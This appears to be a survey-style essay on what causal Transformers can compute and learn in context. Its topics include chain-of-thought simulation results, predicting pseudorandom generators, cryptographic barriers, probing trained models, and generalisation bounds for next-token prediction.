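Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, use one causal Transformer throughout. They prove that it can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine with $t$ generated tokens, plus those needed to write the output. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions in which it moved along its tapes. No token stores a whole tape, so the network has to find out what the current cell contains:

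1. Attention averages all earlier moves. This gives the current position $h$ divided by the number of tokens $i$.
2. The network forms the vector $(h/i,\,1/i,\,-h/i,\,-1/i)$ and scales it to length one, which removes the division by $i$. Two visits to the same cell now have the same vector.
3. Attention retrieves the most recent earlier token with that vector and reads off the symbol written there.

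For example, the first two entries for cell 3 are $(0.3, 0.1)$ at token 10 and $(0.06, 0.02)$ at token 50, which point in the same direction.

The construction assumes that attention puts equal weight on all the highest-scoring positions, that a position cannot attend to itself, and that layer normalisation can act on selected parts of a vector. Kolaitis and Sengupta also list a 2026 proof that softmax Transformers with on the order of $\log n$ bits can simulate any Turing machine if they can generate an unlimited number of tokens.

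How much intermediate tokens help depends on how many there are. With a linear number, Merrill and Sabharwal's Transformer can simulate every finite automaton, so it can track the cups. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P. But Li and colleagues prove that Transformers with only on the order of $\log n$ intermediate tokens stay within TC⁰ if their numbers have a fixed number of decimal places and on the order of $\log n$ bits. So few tokens can form only polynomially many sequences, and a circuit can check all of them in parallel.

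Li and colleagues also prove that a fixed-depth Transformer with a fixed number of bits can simulate a circuit of $T$ gates with on the order of $T$ tokens. Its position vectors list the type and the inputs of each gate. This list can differ for each input length, so the answers can again be encoded in the choice of network. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this loophole by using one network for all lengths.

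Li and colleagues trained Transformers to compose permutations of five elements. Without intermediate tokens, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Shallow models that generated the partial results solved the task. To test whether the extra training labels were responsible, the researchers also trained models to output the partial results without feeding them back as input. These models still did badly, which suggests that the feedback was responsible.

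### A single neuron is enough

*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, October 2026) removes the main limitation of Malach's result by proving that one neuron with the same weights at every step can simulate any threshold circuit. Simulating a circuit with $s$ gates and $n$ inputs takes on the order of $s^2$ generated tokens and $ns+s^2$ weights.

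The neuron multiplies each bit by a weight that depends only on how many steps ago the bit appeared, so connections that span the same number of steps have to share a weight. If four gates produced their values at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, the connections from gate 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 would all share a weight because each spans one step. Steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 avoid this problem because the six distances between them are all different (1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6). Each connection then has its own weight, and the neuron outputs zero at the steps in between.

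A 1941 construction by Paul Erdős and Pál Turán gives $s$ such steps, and the last one comes after on the order of $s^2$ steps. The input bits need similar spacing, so a fixed procedure first spreads them out. In an earlier construction with a shared neuron, the number of steps grew exponentially with the circuit's depth.

| Result | Predictor | What it simulates | Generated tokens | Same weights at every step | One model for all input lengths |
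|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malach | Linear | Circuit with $T$ gates | $T$ | No | No |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Fixed-depth Transformer | $t$ steps of a Turing machine | $t$, plus the output | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed-depth Transformer | Circuit with $T$ gates | Order $T$ | Yes | No |
| Magen and colleagues | One neuron | Circuit with $s$ gates | Order $s^2$ | Yes | No |

For a Turing machine that runs for $\tau$ steps, the neuron needs $\tau^2$ tokens, up to logarithmic factors. Attention needs fewer because it can look up an earlier token by its content, whereas the neuron can only look back a fixed distance. Magen and colleagues prove that any construction that gives each connection its own weight in this direct way needs on the order of $s^2$ tokens, though cleverer constructions might need fewer.

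The intermediate tokens also matter for training. Linear programming can efficiently find suitable weights from complete computations, but if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn these neurons in general from only inputs and final answers. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on such functions.

These theorems concern models that generate their own intermediate tokens. A Transformer that must continue a given sequence without first generating such tokens has to compute the next token in one pass, so the TC⁰ bound still applies.

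### A generator with sixteen states

Many rules that look complicated need very little computation. A linear congruential generator is a standard way to produce numbers that look random:

$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+c \bmod m .$$

A linear congruential generator computes each number by multiplying the previous one by $a$, adding $c$ and taking the remainder after division by $m$. Constant-depth circuits can do this. Inferring $a$ and $c$ from the prompt is harder for a predictor.

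With $a=5$, $c=3$ and $m=16$, the sequence that starts at 0 visits all 16 possible numbers before it repeats:

| Tokens | 1–4 | 5–8 | 9–12 | 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0, 3, 2, 13 | 4, 7, 6, 1 | 8, 11, 10, 5 | 12, 15, 14, 9 |
| Remainder mod 8 | 0, 3, 2, 5 | 4, 7, 6, 1 | 0, 3, 2, 5 | 4, 7, 6, 1 |
| Remainder mod 4 | 0, 3, 2, 1 | 0, 3, 2, 1 | 0, 3, 2, 1 | 0, 3, 2, 1 |

The long period follows from a theorem of Hull and Dobell. The theorem requires that $c$ and $m$ have no common factor, that every prime factor of $m$ divides $a-1$, and that 4 divides $a-1$ if 4 divides $m$.

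An induction head has nothing to copy here until 0 reappears at token 17. The kernel method for periodic sequences also becomes reliable only after a full cycle.

A predictor that knows the form of the rule and the modulus needs only three tokens. The increment cancels when we subtract neighbouring numbers, so each difference is $a$ times the previous one, modulo 16. The tokens 0, 3, 2 have differences 3 and −1, which gives

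$$3a\equiv-1 \pmod{16}.$$

Since $3\cdot11=33\equiv1$, the solution is $a\equiv-11\equiv5$. The first transition then gives $c=3$, and the next prediction is $5\cdot2+3=13$, which is correct. This works from any starting number because the differences are always odd, so we can divide by them modulo 16.

Even the modulus $m$ can be inferred from the first five tokens, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4. Their differences are 3, −1, 11 and −9. For any three successive differences $d_1,d_2,d_3$, $d_1d_3-d_2^2$ is a multiple of $m$. This gives 32 and −112, whose greatest common divisor is 16, so $m$ divides 16. Since 13 appears in the sequence, $m$ must be greater than 13, so it is 16.

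### What trained Transformers learn

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained causal Transformers on such generators from random initial weights. In one set of experiments, the modulus was fixed, for example at 2,048. The models trained on 100,000 sequences and were tested on sequences with new multipliers and increments. All test sequences had the longest possible period.

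A single layer with one attention head was enough, but it did not use the three-token algebra. Its accuracy rose in steps, with jumps at tokens 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

The table for $m=16$ shows why. The remainders modulo 4 repeat every four tokens and the remainders modulo 8 every eight, so the lower binary digits have short periods, and a model can copy them from a token 4 or 8 places back. Longer jumps also simplify the rest of the rule. In the example, $x_{t+4}=x_t+4 \bmod 16$, which needs no multiplication.

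The trained layer attended mostly to the tokens $2^k$ and $2^{k-1}$ places back, where $k$ was the largest value the prompt allowed. When Tao and colleagues blocked attention to every token except the highest-scoring one, the layer still copied the lowest $k$ binary digits but could no longer predict the higher ones, which depended on weaker attention to several other tokens.

For moduli from $2^{16}$ to $2^{32}$, the models had two layers, and each number was split into base-256 digits. The number of sequence elements needed for perfect accuracy grew roughly like $m^{1/4}$, so making the modulus 16 times as large doubled that number. Waiting for the cycle to repeat would take about $m$ elements, while predicting by algebra takes three for any of these moduli. So the models found structure in the sequences but used far more of the prompt than necessary.

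When the modulus was also new, the models needed at least three layers. Tao and colleagues say it is generally unclear whether such thresholds arise because shallower networks cannot compute the solution or because training does not find it. One attention head estimated the modulus from the largest numbers so far in the sequence. When the researchers replaced this head's output with its output on a sequence with modulus 1,024, the model often predicted numbers below 1,024.

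A rough estimate of the modulus can be enough to identify it because the periods of the lower digits provide further evidence. In one case the estimate was 2,033 and the model could already copy the lowest five binary digits, which suggests that the modulus is a multiple of 32. The multiple nearest to the estimate is 2,048, the true modulus. Tao and colleagues inferred this step from the model's accuracies and did not work out how it computes the higher digits.

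The models learned to copy short cycles early in training and to predict longer ones much later. Models trained only on short cycles never learned the general rule, while models trained only on long cycles learned it without the delay. The choice of training sequences therefore affected whether the models learned a rule they were able to represent.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, extended this to permuted congruential generators, which hide their internal state by shifting, mixing and cutting off its binary digits. Their models predicted new sequences in tasks beyond published classical attacks, even when the output was only a single bit. The number of elements needed in the prompt grew like $\sqrt m$, and the largest modulus $m$ was $2^{22}$. NumPy's version has $2^{128}$ internal states, so if the same growth continued, the model would need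 a prompt of about $2^{64}$ numbers.

### Generators that no efficient model can predict

A cryptographic pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish from coin flips. Magen and colleagues note that such generators exist if one-way functions exist.

An accurate next-token predictor could be used as such a test. Suppose it predicted 60% of the generator's bits correctly. It would be right about 600 times on 1,000 bits of the generator's output, but only about 500 times on 1,000 coin flips, so counting its correct predictions would show which string came from the generator. So no efficient predictor can do noticeably better than chance.

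This also limits in-context learning of rules of the form $x_{t+1}=f(x_t)$. For example, $f$ could be a secure cipher that turns one 128-bit block into another, with a different secret 128-bit key for each sequence. Anyone who knows the key can compute the next token quickly, and a small network could store any single key. But one efficient network that predicted the sequences for all keys would break the cipher.

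The prompt contains enough information to identify the key, because a few transitions almost certainly fit only one. A predictor that tried all $2^{128}$ keys, about $3\times10^{38}$, would find it. The barrier does not contradict universality theorems, because they guarantee that a sufficiently large network exists without limiting its size. Such a network could contain a table of keys too large to use in practice.

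Generating a polynomial number of intermediate tokens does not help either. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that if a Transformer generates $t$ tokens, an ordinary computer can simulate it in roughly $n^2+t^2$ time. When $t$ is polynomial, the Transformer with its intermediate tokens is therefore still an efficient predictor and cannot break the cipher. It could try every key, but that would take exponentially many tokens.

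## Why trained causal models predict so well remains open

The constructions prove that causal Transformers can follow many kinds of rule. To explain why trained models predict so well, we would also have to know what computation training produces and why it suits the data. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* lists two separate questions: whether a suitable Transformer exists, and which algorithm a trained one encodes.

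Researchers cannot identify a trained model's algorithm from good predictions alone, because different computations can give the same answers. For rotations of unit vectors in the plane, least squares and the shortcut that computes the angle from the last two tokens are both exact once the prompt has three tokens. Measuring error on longer prompts of this kind therefore cannot distinguish them, but testing vectors of a different length can, because only the shortcut fails on those. To find out what a trained model computes, researchers have to examine its internals or test it on inputs where the candidate algorithms give different answers.

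Good prediction is harder to explain for text, because we do not know whether text follows any of the rules in the proofs. A language model may therefore rely on a computation that nobody has yet written down as a construction.

### Looking inside trained models

Von Oswald and colleagues trained seven-layer softmax Transformers, with feed-forward networks and normalisation, on noisy linear systems. Each sequence had its own random orthogonal matrix, and the models received the bare tokens. The researchers then used probes, which are linear models trained to reconstruct a chosen quantity from the vectors inside a network.

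A probe could reconstruct token 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50, but older tokens much less well. Training had produced the augmented tokens that the constructions need. When each token showed only part of the system's state, the first layer carried several earlier tokens forward. Least squares would need them too, since several partial observations together can determine the full state.

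Probes reconstructed the next token with increasing accuracy in later layers. They also recovered the current token multiplied by the regularised inverse matrix from the least-squares formula. The theoretical algorithm approximates this inverse and then takes a gradient step. The errors of three-layer and seven-layer models fell with prompt length almost exactly as the algorithm's errors did with three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings for accuracy, not to match the models.

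A shared mistake is stronger evidence of a similar method than a shared error curve is. Without retraining, the same models received separate regression examples in the order $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2$ and so on. A model that pairs every token with its successor will also treat $y_1\to x_2$ as an example, although $x_2$ is unrelated to $y_1$. The models' error rose briefly before it fell, and so did the error of least squares applied to the same overlapping pairs. Large language models show a similar initial rise.

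Trained models match the constructions less closely in the details. In a six-layer linear attention model, 16 numbers per head could replace 3,200 trained ones with almost no loss of accuracy, but von Oswald and colleagues found the resulting formula hard to relate to their construction. Sander and Peyré trained a six-layer model starting from their constructed weights, and it became more accurate than the construction. Probes can show that information is present in a model, but they can't show that the model uses it.

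### One model, several algorithms

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested whether language models use an algorithm as well as whether it is present in them. They gave twelve pretrained models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sequences from 75 hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state follows a Markov chain and emits a random symbol at each step. The language models received no further training. On long prompts, their predictions generally approached those of an ideal predictor that has the true probabilities.

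Three kinds of algorithm came close to the language models' behaviour:

- a linear function of the last few symbols
- a linear function of the exact combination of those symbols
- a spectral method, which estimates how often pairs and triples of symbols occur and uses this to update a running estimate of the hidden state

None of the three algorithms matched the models on every system and at every prompt length. Dai and colleagues also prove that Transformers of logarithmic depth can implement all three, so we can't tell which one a model uses from the fact that a construction exists.

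Researchers tested whether Qwen-3-1.7B, a 28-layer model, uses the information in part of an internal vector. They replaced that part with the matching part from a different sequence. If the model uses that information, its prediction should change accordingly.

| | Latest symbol nearly reveals the state | Noisy symbols, slowly changing state |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can find the bigram prediction | Yes | Yes |
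| Replacing the bigram prediction steers the output | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Replacing the prediction from the last four symbols steers the output | Yes | Yes |

In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe could find the probabilities of the hidden states, but even replacing the whole vector did not steer the output. The probe results on linear systems need a similar check of whether changing the vector changes the output.

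Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn approximations that use a limited window of recent symbols, even where a longer memory would predict better. The evidence supports this ranking of the candidate algorithms more strongly than it identifies an exact one. The candidates' predictions overlap, so replacing one partly changes the others.

Predicting even pure rotations can require more than one mechanism. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer Transformer on prompts that switch back and forth between several five-dimensional orthogonal systems. A label marks the start of each segment, and when a label reappears, its sequence resumes where it stopped. The sequence that a label refers to changes from prompt to prompt.

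The model needs the label to predict the first state after it. It can predict the second and later states without the label, because the first state must equal one of the earlier matrices applied to the last state of that matrix's sequence, which identifies the system. Daniels and colleagues call this "Bayesian-style" prediction because each observation shifts probability between candidate systems.

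The model learned to continue a resumed sequence much earlier in training than it learned to restart one from its label. When the researchers pruned the network's connections, they found separate circuits for the two tasks. They saw a similar gap in training checkpoints of the OLMo language model, which learned to continue a translation before it learned to begin one. An uninterrupted rotation may need only one mechanism, but prompts that mix topics or tasks are common in practice.

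### Copying and counting

A much simpler explanation is that models copy from the prompt. *Context parroting* (2025) turns this into a forecasting method, which finds the earlier stretch of the prompt that best matches the last $D$ tokens and repeats what came after it. The idea came from Chronos, a pretrained time-series model that often forecasts chaotic systems by copying directly from the prompt. An induction head with very sharp attention copies in much the same way.

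Copying needs a close match, and close matches become rare as the dimension grows. Dividing each coordinate's range into ten parts gives ten cells in one dimension but 100,000 in five. Six tokens are enough to work out a noise-free linear rule in five dimensions. Von Oswald and colleagues compared similarity-based retrieval with least squares on linear systems, using the same number of tokens per dimension. The error of retrieval grew with the dimension, while that of least squares hardly changed. Copying is therefore a poor explanation for their models, though it may be a good one for low-dimensional series that nearly repeat themselves.

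Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, found that Transformers do something between copying and fitting a rule. They trained each two-layer Transformer, with one head per layer, on one physical system and tested it on another, for 100 pairs of systems. The input was only one coordinate of each system, rounded to a finite set of values.

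On a family of systems with 3 to 25 variables, a trained model behaved like a Markov chain whose order grew in proportion to the dimension of the system's motion. It used more of the past when more of the system was hidden. As prompts got longer, its errors fell at about the rate expected from counting transitions. Bao and colleagues argue that this goes beyond copying, since the model combines statistics from the whole prompt. However, the boundary between copying and combining statistics is not sharp, because softmax attention can shift gradually from averaging many matches to retrieving the best one.

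Lai and colleagues say it is an open question whether large forecasting models learn general strategies for forecasting from the prompt. Their own looped models are not evidence either way, because they perform gradient descent by design.

### Methods faster than gradient descent

If trained models do solve least-squares problems, they may use a faster method than gradient descent. Newton's method approximates the inverse of a matrix $S$ by

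$$X_{k+1}=X_k(2I-SX_k),\qquad I-SX_{k+1}=(I-SX_k)^2 .$$

Each Newton step squares the remaining error, whereas each Richardson step multiplies it by a fixed factor. If 90% of the error remains at the start and the Richardson factor is 0.9, seven Richardson steps leave $0.9^8$, or 43%, while seven Newton steps leave $0.9^{128}$, about a millionth.

The algorithm that matched the models of von Oswald and colleagues uses Chebyshev iteration, in which each step uses the previous two results. This is faster than Richardson iteration but, unlike Newton's method, does not square the error at each step. Their seven-layer softmax models also remained less accurate than a two-layer model with a built-in least-squares solver. If every layer had carried out a Newton step, little of that gap should have remained, unless the data covered the different directions very unevenly. This is only indirect evidence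 against Newton's method, because a Newton step might take several layers.

### Attention as Bayesian estimation

The Bayesian account also has a version for a single attention layer. Suppose that one earlier position holds the information we need, but we do not know which. All positions are equally likely at first, all keys have the same length, and the query is the key of the right position plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that position $s$ is the right one is

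$$p(s\mid q)=\frac{e^{\langle q,k_s\rangle/\sigma^2}}{\sum_r e^{\langle q,k_r\rangle/\sigma^2}} .$$

This is softmax attention, and setting $\sigma^2=\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the keys, gives the usual scaling. The layer outputs the average of the values weighted by these probabilities, which is the estimate of the right value with the smallest expected squared error.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) shows that this does not yet guarantee good predictions, because an average can discard information. For example, the value may be certain to be 0 in one prompt and equally likely to be −1 or 1 in another. The average is 0 in both, although different tokens may follow.

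Chedid divides the excess loss into two parts. If $h$ is the prompt, $r$ the vector computed from it, $x$ the next token and $\hat p$ the model's prediction, we can write this as

$$\mathbb E\log\frac{p(x\mid h)}{\hat p(x\mid r)}=I(x;h\mid r)+\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid r)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot\mid r)\bigr).$$

The first term is the useful information that $r$ has lost. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the output layer uses the information that remains. Both must be small for the model to predict well, and Chedid leaves open when this happens in trained models.

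### Memorising text

Perhaps large models predict well because they have stored so many contexts. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, calculate how many a model can store. With a vocabulary of $\omega$ tokens, each context has $\omega-1$ free probabilities, because they must add up to one. A model with $k$ parameters can therefore fit arbitrary distributions for at most

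$$\frac{k}{\omega-1}$$

contexts. When the distributions come from counts in a text, the limit is about twice as high.

A model with 100 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could thus fit about a million arbitrary contexts. Language models train on trillions of tokens, and almost every position in a long text has a context that has never occurred before. A model that predicts well across all these contexts must be using regularities in the text.

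Madden and colleagues also prove that a one-layer Transformer reaches this limit up to a constant factor. Its attention layer turns every context into a different nonzero number, and the feed-forward network fits the next-token probabilities as a function of that number. But a plain weighted average of the tokens works just as well in the proof, so storage capacity is no reason to prefer attention.

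### Bounds for new sequences

Generalisation bounds limit how much worse a model can do on new sequences than on its training data, or than an ideal predictor. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, assume that the probability of the next token $w$ is proportional to

$$\exp\bigl(\langle g(\text{last } r_1 \text{ tokens}),\phi_1(w)\rangle+\langle h(\text{last } r_2 \text{ tokens}),\phi_2(w)\rangle\bigr),$$

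where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ turn tokens into vectors. The function $g$ is the same for all documents and represents general features of the language. The function $h$ varies from document to document and represents the topic or situation, so the model has to infer it from the prompt.

For $n$ training documents of length $T$ and a vocabulary of size $W$, the expected excess loss is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

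$$\frac Wn+n^{-1/(1+ar_1)}+T^{-1/(1+br_2)}+W^{-1/b},\qquad a=\frac{m_1}{2\beta_1},\quad b=\frac{m_2-1}{2\beta_2}.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the dimensions of the token vectors, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure how smooth $g$ and $h$ are. The terms come from learning the token vectors, learning $g$, inferring $h$ from one document, and having finitely many tokens. With $\beta_2=1$, $m_2=3$ and $r_2=2$, the third term is $T^{-1/3}$, so documents must be eight times as long to halve it. With $r_2=4$ instead, they must be 32 times as long.

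Simple counting would do far worse, because few of the possible two-token contexts occur even once in a given document. The Transformer in the proof avoids this problem by acting as a softened induction head, which averages over similar contexts as well as identical ones. This works because $h$ is smooth.

The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, and the related bound by Furuya and colleagues for continuous rules also does not establish whether training succeeds. The theorem also requires the functions $g$ and $h$ to be bounded, so the model cannot give most tokens the negligible probabilities they have in real text. Kong and colleagues say they do not intend the model for generating text.

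Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, make no assumption that training succeeds or that the model can represent the true rule. They assume that the data come from $N$ independent Markov sequences of length $T$. On average, the test loss then exceeds the training loss by at most

$$\bigl(2B(1+2\rho)+\log d\bigr)\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,I}{2NT}} .$$

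In this formula, $B$ bounds the model's outputs, $\rho$ is the context length, $d$ is the vocabulary size, and $\tau$ measures how slowly the influence of earlier tokens fades. $I$ is the mutual information between the training data and the learned weights, which measures how much one could infer about the data from the weights.

The bound is far too loose to explain the accuracy of real models. With $B=10$, a context of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 10,000 and a million nats of information in the weights, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would require about three quadrillion training tokens, even for data whose dependence on the past fades as fast as possible. A refined version of the bound still requires at least 17 trillion. A third version can lower the requirement further if a simpler model would have nearly the same gap.

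Its qualitative prediction fits the experiments better. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, longer contexts reduced training loss more than loss on new data, so the gap widened even though both fell. On a real-world time series, extending the context beyond about 24 hours did not clearly improve predictions on new data.

### Weights learned from real text

Other researchers start from actual text and ask what gradient descent does with it. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, study attention-only Transformers with very small random initial weights. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the output matrix is approximately

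$$W_O\approx s\eta\,\bar B,\qquad \bar B_{ij}=P(i)\Bigl(P(j\mid i)-\frac1{|V|}\Bigr),$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$, $P(j\mid i)$ is how often $j$ follows it, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. So the output matrix first learns bigrams.

The value matrices grow more slowly, in proportion to $\eta^2$. They combine the bigram statistics with a second table of how often one token appears anywhere before another, which can link a country to its capital. The query and key matrices change last, in proportion to $\eta^4$. They also depend on which tokens, such as "car" and "truck", are roughly interchangeable because they tend to follow the same words.

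These formulas contain statistics of the training text, not steps of an algorithm that learns a new rule from each prompt. However, the theorem covers only a very short period of training. For four layers and 256-token sequences, its conditions allow at most five gradient descent steps, after which the predicted probabilities are still almost uniform. In experiments by Im and colleagues, the formulas continued to match the learned weights beyond that stage, but the theorem does not explain why.

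### Is attention the reason?

Sander and Peyré suggest that attention is particularly well suited to learning rules from a prompt. To estimate $W$, a model has to invert a matrix that depends on all earlier tokens. They believe recurrent networks would need more layers to pass this information along, but they leave the question open, both for these networks and for state-space models, a related family of networks that update a fixed-size memory.

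For linear attention, the contrast with recurrent networks disappears. A causal linear attention layer can process a sequence one token at a time by updating a matrix:

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+(W_Ve_t)(W_Ke_t)^\top,\qquad e_t\leftarrow e_t+M_tW_Qe_t .$$

The linear stack in the paper's proof is therefore also a deep recurrent network with two memory matrices per layer, so the theorem about rotations holds for recurrent networks of the same depth.

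The inverse doesn't require many layers either, since the mesa-layer designed by von Oswald and colleagues computes it in a single recurrent layer. Their most accurate model placed a softmax attention layer before the mesa-layer, and models built only from mesa-layers generally did worse. The softmax layer mainly stored each token next to its predecessor. A short convolution, which mixes each token with its neighbours, can do this too. Lai and colleagues write their gradient step as linear attention preceded by such convolutions, and note that modern versions of linear attention depend on these convolutions.

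Later work extends the range of such models. MesaNet uses a parallel mesa-layer in language models, and Kaczmarz Linear Attention performs the whole pass of the rotation stack in one layer. A single layer of the state-space model Mamba can estimate the transition probabilities of a Markov chain.

Recurrent layers can do all this because these rules need only a short summary of the prompt. Least squares needs only two $d\times d$ matrices, however long the prompt is. In 15 dimensions, these hold 450 numbers, compared with 15,000 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens.

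Exact recall has no such summary. If a recurrent network reads $k$ arbitrary bits and may be asked for any one of them, its memory serves as Alice's message and must hold all $k$ bits, however many layers the network has. A two-layer Transformer meets this requirement by keeping a vector for every token, so its storage grows with the prompt. Attention therefore has a provable advantage in exact recall, but not in learning linear rules, where Sander and Peyré expected one.

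### Simple rules, or data and training?

One can defend studying simple rules as the usual way to begin a theory. The constructions led to specific predictions, such as that the first layer pairs neighbouring tokens, and experiments on trained models confirmed them. The constructions also led to new kinds of layer. Sander and Peyré present their theorem as a step towards more general rules, and their experiment with a nonlinear rule gives some reason to expect progress. Von Oswald and colleagues say that more work is needed to describe such learned algorithms outside controlled experiments.

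A Transformer has the same architecture before and after training, so the architecture alone cannot explain why the trained weights predict well. Zhao argues that the training data shape the algorithm a model applies to its prompts. For example, if the inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, training can favour a gradient step that corrects for the imbalance.

In the experiments above, von Oswald and colleagues drew a new matrix for every training sequence. A model could not minimise the loss by storing one matrix, so their models learned to estimate each matrix from the prompt. Dai and colleagues also trained a small Transformer on a single hidden Markov model. The rule never changed, so the model did not have to learn it from the prompt. One layer with one head was enough, and its output weights came close to those of the best fixed linear predictor based on the last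 eight symbols.

The data also affect how well a learned strategy transfers. Across 500 pairs of systems, Bao and colleagues found that the error on a new system rose with that system's statistical distance from the training system (rank correlation 0.72). During training, the error on new systems began to rise while the training error was still falling.

I think the objection correctly identifies what is missing, but the constructions are still useful. They provide exact candidates for what a model might compute, without which probes and interventions would have nothing to test. But they don't provide a way to predict from the training data which candidate gradient descent will produce. For real text, Im and colleagues can predict this only for the first few training steps.
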